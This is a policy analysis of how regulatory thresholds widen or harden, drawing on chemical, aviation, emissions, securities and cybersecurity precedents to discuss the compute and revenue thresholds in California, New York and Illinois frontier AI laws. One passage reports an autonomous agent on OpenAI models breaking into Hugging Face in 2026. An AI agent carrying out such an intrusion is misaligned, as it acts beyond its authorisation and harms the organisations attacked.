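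An explosion at a chemical plant in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers in 1995. Unions asked OSHA to extend its process safety rules to more reactive chemicals, meaning those that can explode or give off toxic gas when they overheat or mix with something else. OSHA put the idea on its agenda but dropped it in 2001. The next year the Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, published a study of 167 serious incidents with reactive chemicals since 1980, which had killed 108 people. More than half of the incidents involved chemicals that the federal process safety rules did not list, and the board formally recommended wider coverage.

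The board has no power to make rules. OSHA must reply to the board's recommendations within 180 days but doesn't have to follow them. California's Department of Technology is in an even weaker position, since the Legislature doesn't have to reply to its recommendations.

In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The ammonium nitrate that exploded was not on OSHA's list. President Obama told agencies to review their rules, and OSHA asked the public for evidence that December and consulted small businesses in 2016. It held another public meeting in 2022. By the mid-2020s it still had not proposed a wider list, about 30 years after the unions' request.

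In 2015 OSHA tried to widen the scope of its 1992 rules by memorandum. The rules exempt retail sites, and the agency had long treated dealers that sold mostly to farmers as retailers. The memorandum defined retail more narrowly, which would have brought many fertiliser dealers into scope. A federal appeals court threw it out a year later because OSHA had changed a safety standard without first publishing a proposal and taking comments.

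Part of the explanation is that OSHA makes all its rules slowly. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a new safety standard. Few political appointees stay that long. The statute sets no deadline for OSHA's decisions, so a company that opposes a wider list can ask for more analysis and wait for the next election.

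### Two phased rules that courts struck down

EPA's 2010 rule on permits for greenhouse gases is the closest of these precedents to a deliberate plan to start with the largest companies and add smaller ones. The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or substantially expand a major source of pollution. Congress defined a major source as one that can emit 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on its type. That threshold suits pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, but even a large apartment building can emit that much carbon dioxide. Once EPA began to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, it concluded that the permit rules applied to these gases too. It estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and that the number of sites covered by a separate operating permit programme would grow from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million.

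To avoid this, EPA replaced the statutory numbers with much higher ones and planned to consider lowering them in stages.

| Stage | Sources that needed a permit covering greenhouse gases |
|---|---|
| From January 2011 | Only sites that already needed a permit because of other pollutants |
| From July 2011 | Also new sites emitting at least 100,000 tons a year, and sites of that size that expanded by at least 75,000 tons |
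| By July 2012 | EPA would consider a lower threshold, but no lower than 50,000 tons; it made no change |
| By April 2016 | EPA would decide about smaller sites after a study; the rule did not survive that long |

In June 2014, in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could not require a permit from a site because of its greenhouse gases alone. The ruling ended the July 2011 widening after just under three years. The Court also held that an agency can't rewrite a clear number in a statute just because the number leads to an unworkable result. The majority saw the prospect of millions of permits as a sign that Congress never meant these provisions to apply to greenhouse gases.

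EPA lost little coverage in the ruling, because the Court let it regulate greenhouse gases at sites that already needed a permit for another pollutant. Those sites produced about 83% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions from fixed sources, compared with the 86% EPA would have covered under its own thresholds. The narrow first stage was therefore legally sound and covered nearly all the emissions EPA sought to regulate. Widening the scope in the second stage would have added only about three percentage points, and it exposed the whole scheme to a lawsuit.

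The more recent case concerns medical tests that hospitals and laboratories design for their own use, for example to look for a rare genetic disorder. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had maintained for decades that it could regulate these laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, but it had mostly chosen not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would end this leniency over four years. Laboratories would start reporting harmful errors in May 2025 and register their tests a year later. Advance review would begin with the highest-risk tests in November 2027 and extend to the others in May 2028.

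Trade associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas cancelled the entire rule, five weeks before the first stage was due to begin. He ruled that a laboratory-developed test is a service that professionals perform, and that Congress had given FDA power only over manufactured devices. FDA did not appeal, and formally withdrew the rule in September. The gradual schedule did not protect the rule, because the judge objected to the agency's authority over the tests, and that objection applied equally to the mild first stage and the demanding last one.

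### Why the inventory grew when the others did not

Congress had explicitly authorized EPA to add industries to the inventory. It gave EPA no such authority over the permit thresholds, because it had set those numbers in the statute. FDA relied on a broad reading of the word "device" in a 1976 law. Whether an agency had explicit authority explains the court cases well, and recent rulings have made this more important.

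Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The judge in the FDA case applied *Loper Bright*. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court had already required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A company might well argue that a sweeping extension of AI rules is such a decision.

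Explicit powers are more likely to survive a court challenge. *Loper Bright* lets Congress deliberately leave a choice to an agency, with a judge checking that the agency stayed within limits and gave good reasons. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court also rejected an argument that Congress had handed over too much of its own authority when it let a regulator set charges on telephone companies. An AI law that let the Commerce Department lower a named compute threshold for stated reasons would probably be upheld. The department would be taking a large risk if it tried to get the same result from a general phrase such as "advanced AI".

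Federal regulations can now be challenged for longer after they are issued. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the usual six-year limit for challenging a regulation starts when the regulation first harms the company that sues. A start-up founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a threshold that an agency set in 2027, unless the statute had a stricter deadline.

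These decisions govern federal agencies. State courts would judge a power that California or Illinois gave to its own officials. EU courts usually give the Commission discretion on technical questions, but in 2022 the General Court annulled a delegated act that had classified some powdered forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer, because the experts behind it had misjudged a key study. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment in 2025.

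OSHA also had a clear power and hardly used it, so that can't be the whole explanation. The burden of compliance probably mattered too. A mine added to the inventory had to estimate its releases and fill in forms, while a plant under OSHA's rules has to analyse its hazards, maintain its equipment to a set standard, train its workers and audit itself at least every three years. Companies have more reason to spend a decade resisting OSHA's requirements.

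The inventory also gave campaigners, newspapers and state agencies data they relied on, and they noticed when EPA removed some of it in 2006. Nobody receives a yearly report on the chemicals that OSHA has left off its list. Those gaps get attention after an explosion and are then forgotten, which suits an agency that would rather not act. Leadership helped too, since both big expansions of the inventory came under one administration that wanted them.

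Four cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed, but they suggest that an agency could extend the lighter duties in the AI laws, such as publishing basic facts about a new model, more easily than yearly audits. The Commission's power over the EU threshold is as explicit as EPA's power over the inventory, but lowering the threshold would impose all the systemic-risk duties on the newly covered developers at once. A developer just below 10^25 therefore has as much to lose from a lower threshold as a chemical plant has from a longer OSHA list.

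## Widening by a new law

If officials can't widen a law's scope, or never do, the legislature has to. A legislature doesn't need anyone's permission to extend its own law, so a new statute avoids the problem that defeated the greenhouse gas permits and the rule on laboratory tests. But supporters have to win a majority again, this time over opposition from companies that had no reason to fight the first law.

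Legislators also need a reason to return to a subject they may think they have dealt with. A review clause gives them one by requiring officials to report by a fixed date on how the law is working. The report provides evidence and sometimes a draft bill. An accident can expose a gap, especially if the company responsible had no duty to prevent it. Companies already in scope may ask for their rivals to be covered too. Legislators elsewhere may copy the law and extend it, which is easier than writing one from scratch.

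### The EU's cybersecurity rules

The EU's first general cybersecurity law, the NIS Directive, entered into force in August 2016. It required operators of essential services in seven sectors, including energy, transport, banking and healthcare, to manage risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services had lighter duties. Because it was a directive, each national government had to pass its own law to apply it, and each also decided which operators were essential. By October 2020, governments had named 15,519 operators, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020).

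Governments made inconsistent choices. One country included almost every hospital, while another with a similar population left out major ones. Five countries named one health operator or none. Governments could also add other types of organisation under national law, but only 11 of the 27 did, and they added very few.

The directive required the Commission to review it by 9 May 2021. The European Parliament had asked in 2019 for an assessment of whether to cover more sectors. In December 2020, the Commission proposed a replacement. It argued that organisations had become so dependent on one another's systems that protecting seven sectors was no longer enough, and that the pandemic had made the problem more urgent.

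The EU adopted the new law, NIS2, in December 2022. The Brussels Times' *EU takes four states to court over cybersecurity law failures* notes that it covers 18 sectors. More importantly, governments no longer pick most of the operators one by one. An organisation of a listed type is normally in scope if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and its assets both exceed €10 million. Eckhardt's *NIS 2 Directive* estimates that the law covers around 160,000 companies and public bodies. That is about ten times the old figure, although the old figure left out digital services.

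NIS2 divides these organisations into "essential" ones, which authorities can inspect routinely, and "important" ones, which they supervise only after seeing signs of a violation. Partly for this reason, the European Commission expected national authorities to need only 20–30% more resources under its preferred option, which was close to the final law. If an authority grew by 25% and supervised ten times as many organisations, it would have an eighth as much staff time for each one (1.25 ÷ 10). Even before NIS2, authorities almost never imposed penalties, and few checked compliance systematically.

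This review led to a wider law, unlike the EU's reviews of polymer registration. This was probably because the Commission had a simple way to choose which organisations to add, based on how many people they employ, which organisations already know. The expected cost was also modest. The Commission assumed that companies in the new sectors would raise their spending on computer security by about 22% over three to four years, from roughly 0.52% to 0.63% of turnover.

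Governments had until 17 October 2024 to put the wider scope into national law. In May 2025 the Commission took formal steps against 19 countries that had missed the deadline, and eight still had no rules that August (Euronews, *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors*, 2025). On 8 July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's highest court and asked for daily fines (Hunton, *European Commission Refers Four Member States to CJEU Over NIS2 Transposition Delays*, 2026). NIS2 can't pass the five-year test before October 2029, even in the countries that met the deadline.

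The Commission has also proposed changes that would mostly make NIS2 less burdensome. Its January 2026 package would ease compliance for 28,700 companies, according to EUbusiness. About 22,500 of these are "small mid-caps", which Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either revenue of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Small mid-caps would stay in scope but could no longer be classed as essential.

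Some organisations would leave the scope altogether. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would exempt micro and small companies that run the internet's address system, and electricity producers with a capacity of 1 megawatt or less. It would also add providers of the EU's digital identity wallets, whatever their size. A&O Shearman's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* also lists operators of submarine infrastructure among the additions. Reed Smith, in *Proposed amendments to NIS2*, expects a final text in early 2027. If the proposal passes in this form, the great majority of the 160,000 organisations would remain covered, many of them under weaker supervision.

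### From airlines to aircraft makers

American aviation shows how accidents can lead lawmakers to widen a law. A safety management system is a set of procedures for finding hazards before they cause a crash. A company that uses one makes a senior executive accountable for safety, assesses the risk of each hazard it identifies, checks whether its precautions work, and trains staff to report problems.

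In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded in 2010 by ordering the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require safety management systems at airlines. The FAA issued its rule in January 2015 and gave airlines until March 2018 to comply. The rule covered fewer than 100 companies, but they carried nearly all American airline passengers. The FAA wrote the requirements in general terms so that it could later apply them to charter operators, repair stations and manufacturers, but it set no dates for doing so.

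Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The aircraft's design contributed to both crashes, but the 2015 rule applied to airlines, not aircraft manufacturers. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to extend the requirement to manufacturers. The FAA finished the rule in April 2024.

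The 2024 rule added nearly 2,000 charter and commuter operators and several hundred air-tour businesses, but only a few dozen manufacturers. The 2020 Act had not ordered the FAA to include the operators, so the agency relied on its existing powers. It had been under pressure to cover charter companies since 2016, when the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, recommended safety management systems for them. The year before, a charter jet had crashed in Akron, Ohio, killing nine people.

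Congress's order may have helped the operators' case, because the FAA had to write a new rule anyway and could include them in it. OSHA received a similar recommendation about dangerous chemicals but no order from Congress, and it never proposed a longer list.

The airlines' coverage has lasted more than five years. The 2024 widening cannot reach five years until May 2029, and the rule gave the newly covered companies until May 2027 to have their systems in place. The rule also excused one-person operators from several requirements and left out repair stations.

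Coverage did not guarantee good practice. Boeing had already voluntarily adopted a safety management system when a panel blew out of one of its aircraft in flight in January 2024. The next month, an expert group created by the 2020 Act reported a disconnect on safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff.

### Emissions trading

The EU's emissions trading scheme began in 2005 with power stations and heavy industry. The 2003 law that created it required the Commission to report by mid-2006 on whether to add other sectors, and named chemicals, aluminium and transport as candidates. The EU has since passed laws to add all three, at least in part, but the results have varied.

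| Addition | Year of the law | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights within Europe | 2008 | 2012 | Still covered; passes the five-year test |
| Flights between Europe and other regions | 2008 | 2012 | Mostly suspended before airlines had to surrender any permits |
| Aluminium, more chemicals and more gases | 2009 | 2013 | Still covered; passes the five-year test |
| Large ships | 2023 | 2024 | Too early to tell |
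| Fuel for road transport and buildings, in a separate scheme | 2023 | Planned for 2027, postponed to 2028 | Reporting has begun, but suppliers do not yet need permits |

The number of sites in the scheme also changes when countries join or leave. The Florence School of Regulation's *The EU Emissions Trading System* shows many sites joining in 2007 and 2008, when the scheme expanded to Norway and Liechtenstein, and many leaving in 2021, after Brexit. The covered sectors produced about 36% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions in 2022.

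The EU applied the aviation rules to foreign airlines too, partly so that European airlines would not be at a disadvantage on the same routes. The EU's highest court upheld this in December 2011, but other governments objected. China told its airlines not to take part, and in November 2012 the United States passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply.

The Commission proposed a suspension for long-haul flights that same month. The EU has renewed it several times, most recently in 2023, when it extended the suspension to the end of 2026. Long-haul flights produced more than half of the emissions that the aviation law was supposed to cover, so within a year of the widening's start, the suspension had undone most of it.

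After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026 under a digital law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned of consequences, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). An EU law that covers more American AI developers could meet similar resistance.

The EU phased in shipping more slowly, starting with a 2015 law that required shipping companies to monitor and report their emissions. The reports gave officials the data to decide how many permits to add. Companies then had to surrender permits for only 40% of their emissions in 2025 and 70% in 2026, before the requirement rose to 100% in 2027.

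Road fuel and heating were harder to add because voters bear the cost directly. The EU put them in a separate scheme, which protects companies in the original one from unpredictable prices. Several governments still feared a backlash over petrol and heating bills, and in December 2025 negotiators for the governments and the Parliament agreed to delay the new scheme by a year.

### How other carbon markets grew

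In *Scope Expansion of ETS*, Laroche-Theune, Wildgrube and Olarte (2026) compare the EU's experience with that of other carbon markets. They work for the International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum for governments that run or plan such markets, and draw on published case material and information from the officials in charge. They distinguish expansions decided later from those planned in the original law, which they consider easier in many ways because regulators can write rules for the final scope from the beginning and companies know what to expect.

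California's carbon market is an example of a planned expansion. Before the market opened, the state announced that fuel suppliers would join in 2015, and permit prices stayed steady when they did. Expansions decided after a market opens are more disruptive. Companies that join an established market often face its full requirements immediately, while the first participants usually started under lenient rules. An AI developer that came into scope in 2031 could be in the same position if legislators had spent five years adding duties for the largest companies.

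Most of the expansions in the study added a new sector, fuel or region. For example, Germany added coal to its national scheme in 2023 and waste incineration in 2024. The closest equivalent to covering smaller AI developers is lowering a threshold to reach smaller emitters. The study gives only two examples of markets that have already done this, the pilots in Beijing and Chongqing.

Its most consistent advice is to make newcomers report their emissions before they have to pay for them. New Zealand did this with landfills, which reported voluntarily from 2011, had to report from 2012 and had to surrender permits from 2013. A separate waste levy had already required them to install weighbridges, so officials could estimate emissions by multiplying the weight of the waste by a fixed factor. An AI law could likewise require smaller developers to report their training compute and test results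 for a few years, so that the regulator would have this information before deciding whether to require audits.

Québec had more trouble when it added fuel distributors in 2015. Some were very small and did not know how the market worked, and others doubted that it would last. The government helped them register and bid for permits, and fined those that still did not comply. Officials could also point to the industrial companies that had already taken part for two years, which helped persuade the doubters.

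Companies already in a carbon market have a reason to oppose its expansion. If newcomers find it expensive to cut emissions, they will buy permits instead and raise the price for everyone. Expanding an AI law doesn't create this conflict, since auditing a small developer doesn't make OpenAI's audit more expensive unless auditors are scarce.

Laroche-Theune and colleagues concentrate on places that expanded, and do not test whether expansions last. Some of their examples were short-lived. Virginia joined the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market run by a group of eastern US states, in 2021 and left in 2023. New Jersey, a founding member, dropped out for several years before returning in 2020.

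### Illinois copies California's scope

Illinois is the best test so far of whether AI laws widen when other states copy them. Its legislators added yearly audits to the framework they took from California and New York, but kept the same thresholds.

The threshold stayed the same partly because the sponsors wanted the three states to form a national standard in the absence of a federal one. Shaw Local reported this aim when the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5. A different threshold would have undermined that standard, but the same argument applied to adding audits. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI start-ups called the American Innovators Network, complained that the audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework. Legislators added them anyway, so the wish for uniformity can't fully explain the unchanged threshold.

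The companies' positions probably mattered more. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for audits, testified in favour of the bill but did not ask Illinois to cover their smaller rivals. OpenAI argued for a standard that focuses on the most capable models and leaves smaller companies free to innovate. Kudon's members objected to the cost of audits even though the bill exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Kudon expected the bill to cover some of them as they grew or built on other companies' models. Lowering the threshold would have strengthened their opposition without winning the support of any company already covered.

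Opposition to the audits led legislators to delay their start from 2027 to 2028. Legislators also clarified who could carry them out, after the Republican leader in the Senate complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

### After the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the intrusion an unprecedented security incident, and reporters described it as the first known case of an autonomous agent carrying out a cyber operation that nobody expected. If accidents widen AI laws as they widened aviation rules, this incident should have widened them.

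It led mainly to proposals for new powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers of advanced systems to be able to suspend or shut them down. The FRONTIER Act, from the same month, would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Both bills, like the later SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act, target the most advanced models.

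The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to widening coverage in response to the intrusion. Its sponsors cited Hugging Face when they announced it on 9 September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidelines for tracking AI agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do. These could be relevant to organisations of any size that use agents. But the agency usually writes voluntary standards, so the bill might reach many more organisations without placing legal duties on them.

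Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, which they define by what a system can do rather than by its developer's revenue. The ban would apply to small companies too, but it would not extend audit and safety framework requirements to them. None of these bills had become law by early December.

On 2 August, days after the intrusion, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act had set that date in 2024, so the intrusion did not cause the change, and the law's scope stayed the same. An association of small technology companies criticised Europe for responding with silence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the Commission should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, because only about 35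 of its staff work on enforcement. The Commission gave higher figures of 34 people in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, and has asked for 38 more. The shortage of staff gives even supporters of a broad law a reason to delay widening it.

Who was responsible helps explain the lack of any widening. The 737 MAX crashes involved a manufacturer that the safety management rule did not cover, so extending the rule to manufacturers was an obvious response. California's law already covered OpenAI. Extending it to a company with 40 employees would have done nothing to prevent the intrusion, whereas a power to shut down a model, or closer checks before release, might have. A serious incident involving a developer below the thresholds would give legislators a much stronger reason to lower them, but only after someone had been harmed.

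## How a first threshold hardens

The compute threshold in the American state laws started as a placeholder in President Biden's 2023 order. The order is no longer in force, but three states have since written the threshold into law.

A threshold is entrenched when changing it has become politically or legally difficult. This can happen because exempt companies organise to stay exempt, because companies keep themselves small enough to stay below it, or because other legislatures copy the number and come to rely on it. A law can also exempt existing products and never be extended to cover them. Most of this is easier to see in older programmes than in AI laws.

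### An audit that small companies never had to pass

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 deals with internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine them and give an opinion. The original statute made no exception for small public companies.

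The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set the starting dates and let small companies go last. It defined small companies as those with a public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, below $75 million. It reused this figure, which it had applied since 1992 to decide which companies could sell shares with a shorter form, and more recently to decide which ones had to file their reports sooner.

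The temporary arrangement then became permanent in stages:

1. Larger companies started in late 2004, and the cost shocked them. The SEC had predicted about $91,000 per company, not counting the auditor's fee. In a survey by Financial Executives International, 217 mostly large companies reported an average of $4.36 million for the first year, fees included.
2. Between February 2004 and October 2009 the SEC postponed the auditor's duty for small companies six times. The start moved from April 2005 to June 2010.
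3. In 2006 an advisory committee that the SEC had set up on smaller companies recommended exempting many of them, including some far above $75 million. The SEC did not agree, but it kept postponing while it looked for ways to make the audits cheaper.
4. In July 2010, before the first small companies had to file an auditor's opinion, Congress exempted them for good. It did so in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law meant to tighten financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.
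5. In 2012 Congress exempted newly listed companies with less than $1 billion in revenue for up to five years. SEC staff had advised the year before against exempting more companies.
6. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million, which released roughly 500 more.

The group may grow again, because the SEC said in September 2025 that it planned a rule to extend the concessions for newly listed companies and simplify its size categories.

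The statute imposed the duty, but SEC rules set the dates for small companies, and those dates slipped just as Britain's pension and chemicals dates did. Each postponement made the next one easier to defend. Larger companies had already paid to set up their systems, so they had less to gain from repeal. Small companies still faced the whole cost, so they had good reason to keep lobbying. Their best argument was the high cost of the first phase, whereas opponents of the Acid Rain Program had little to argue against because its first phase was cheap.

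Later evidence did not reopen the debate over the exemption, which grew even though the cost of the audit came down. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office found that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than companies with the audit, though the two groups also differ in other ways. In 2025 it reported that companies paid a median of about $219,000, or 13%, more in audit fees in the year they lost the exemption. That is a real burden for a small company, but it is far below the figures that alarmed people in 2005.

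Illinois's first mandatory AI audits could have a similar influence. If they cost far more than legislators expect, every company below $500 million in revenue will have an argument for staying exempt, and that argument may remain persuasive even after the price falls.

### Staying just below

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay small. Researchers can detect this by counting the companies of each size. The count normally changes smoothly as size increases. If a costly duty starts at a certain size, there will be more companies than expected just below it and fewer just above, which economists call bunching.

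Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, looked for bunching among listed American companies just below several thresholds that took effect between 1992 and 2012, and found it at more than one. They used the size of the bunching to work out what the rules cost, reasoning that a company will sacrifice some of its value to stay below a threshold only if it expects compliance to cost more. They estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. But the rules explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies, so most firms evidently tolerated them.

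That estimate covers many duties. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) looks specifically at the Sarbanes-Oxley exemption. It found that exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and announced more bad news than a control group. All three help to keep a company's float down.

The best-known case is France, where many labour laws start at 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. They fitted a model in which better managers run larger firms, and estimated from this gap that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to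 the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 0.7% if wages could fall freely, so the larger figure depends heavily on wages being rigid.

In their model, the rules hurt workers most and benefit small firms, because larger competitors hire less and wages are lower. Small firms therefore have a reason to defend the threshold as well as to stay under it. France made the rules easier on small firms in 2019, and many of the duties now apply only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row.

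Some of the firms that seem to be missing above the threshold may be under-reporting their staff. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared different official records in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?* and concluded that many firms had done this. For a regulator, this is worse than slow growth, because these firms have enough workers to be covered by the rules but avoid the duties.

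AI companies are unlikely to hold their revenue just below $500 million. A company with $490 million in sales would not turn away a $20 million customer to avoid $1 million in compliance costs, and splitting the company would not help because the state laws count affiliates together. Training compute is easier to adjust. Cutting a training run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 9.5 × 10^25 saves about a tenth of the cost and probably makes little difference to the model. The incentive is strongest for a large, profitable company that is not trying to lead the field, because staying under 10^26 operations spares it all the main duties, while a start-up with little revenue would avoid only the light ones.

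People outside the companies probably wouldn't notice models clustering at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates of training compute, such as Epoch AI's, are too rough to reliably distinguish that cluster from models scattered on both sides of the threshold.

### Excusing what already exists

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made companies notify EPA before they manufactured a new chemical. Companies could keep selling the about 62,000 chemicals already in use without testing them. To restrict one of these, EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy.

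EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. After that, EPA had little hope of banning anything less notorious than asbestos, and it largely stopped trying. In 40 years, it used the power behind the asbestos ban to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

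Since Congress changed the law in 2016, EPA has had to evaluate existing chemicals, with at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time and about three years for each. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. But EPA counts around 40,000 chemicals as in use, and evaluating all of them at the minimum pace would take 6,000 years (40,000 ÷ 20 × 3). Nobody intends to evaluate them all, and many are surely harmless, but most old chemicals are still exempt in practice, as they have been since 1976.

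Exempting old products also discourages better ones. A company with a safer substitute had to put it through a review that the old chemical had never undergone.

California's AI law contains a mild version of this. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, so a model released in 2025 and never substantially modified doesn't need a report. This exemption matters less than the one for chemicals did, because companies replace their models within months and a large developer's safety framework has to cover the old ones too. It matters more when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because copies can remain in use for years after the developer has replaced the model. The EU's exemption for older models, by contrast, ends in August 2027.

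### How SB 53 narrowed

The scope of SB 53 narrowed several times in the summer of 2025. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill on 16 July, the text had no revenue threshold. The committee added one of $100 million to protect smaller start-ups. By the committee's second analysis, on 11 September, the threshold was $500 million.

| Version | Threshold for the main duties | Independent audits | Who could change the scope |
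|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Yes | A new state board |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | No | The attorney general, from 2027 |
| SB 53, with the committee's July amendments | The same, plus $100 million in revenue | Every year from 2030 | The attorney general, from 2027 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | The same, plus $500 million in revenue | No | The Legislature, with yearly advice |

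The committee said the later changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Some of the trade groups were still opposed in September, although the committee noted that they may not have had time to update their positions.

The higher revenue threshold matters most for companies that stop growing before they reach it. A company that triples its revenue every year gets from $100 million to $500 million in about a year and a half, so the higher threshold only delays its main duties. A company that levels off at $300 million never has those duties, though it must still publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

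Removing the attorney general's power to update the definition deprived the state of a quick way to keep the threshold up to date. The change did less to hinder later widening, because the July text had already limited that power. It allowed annual updates, but only for well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or ones well behind the leaders, turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to send a proposal to the Legislature, which would need to pass a new law to cover them. The sponsors had set this limit before their opponents asked for anything more.

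The final law is oddly narrow, given why Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, which the committee reproduced, he warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. A year later he signed a bill with the same compute threshold and an added revenue test. The working group he had appointed in between recommended that legislators make it possible to update the numbers and even replace the measures, but the Legislature kept the numbers and asked for an annual report.

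### New York and Illinois adopt the same numbers

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, regardless of their revenue. It also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model.

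Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes went well beyond making the bill more specific. The text published by the New York State Senate replaces the whole original article with one that uses California's definitions almost word for word and drops the yearly audits, the distillation test and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

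The amendment clearly narrowed who has the main duties, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on computing and earned $20 million would have had all the duties under the original Act, but has only the lighter ones under the amended Act. Because the amendment also dropped the distillation test, a distilled copy of a covered model can now fall outside the law.

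The amended law's definition of a frontier model, however, will cover more models. The original definition required more than $100 million in computing costs as well as 10^26 operations. In the earlier example, a run of that size cost about $140 million. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the cost will fall below $100 million in about ten months. Models just above 10^26 operations would then have begun to fall outside New York's law, but the new definition drops the cost test, so they will stay covered. It also counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so further training can push a model over the threshold after its first release.

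IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the change a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules. Illinois followed within months, with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled in significant part on the other two. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the law's compute threshold mirrors the one in the Biden order. Its revenue threshold comes from a late amendment to a California bill.

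### Why a shared number is harder to move

Once three states use the same definition, a state that changes it has to explain why it is departing from the others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) already describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Companies write their compliance plans around the shared definition, and they can then object that any change creates a patchwork of rules, whether or not the new threshold is better.

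More states are likely to copy these frameworks. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* expects many to adopt them wholesale. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share their core elements, and says they are influencing a possible federal bill. OpenAI asked Massachusetts legislators who were considering their own AI rules to look to Illinois for one requirement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A company that would prefer no new law can still argue that any new law should go no further than the existing ones.

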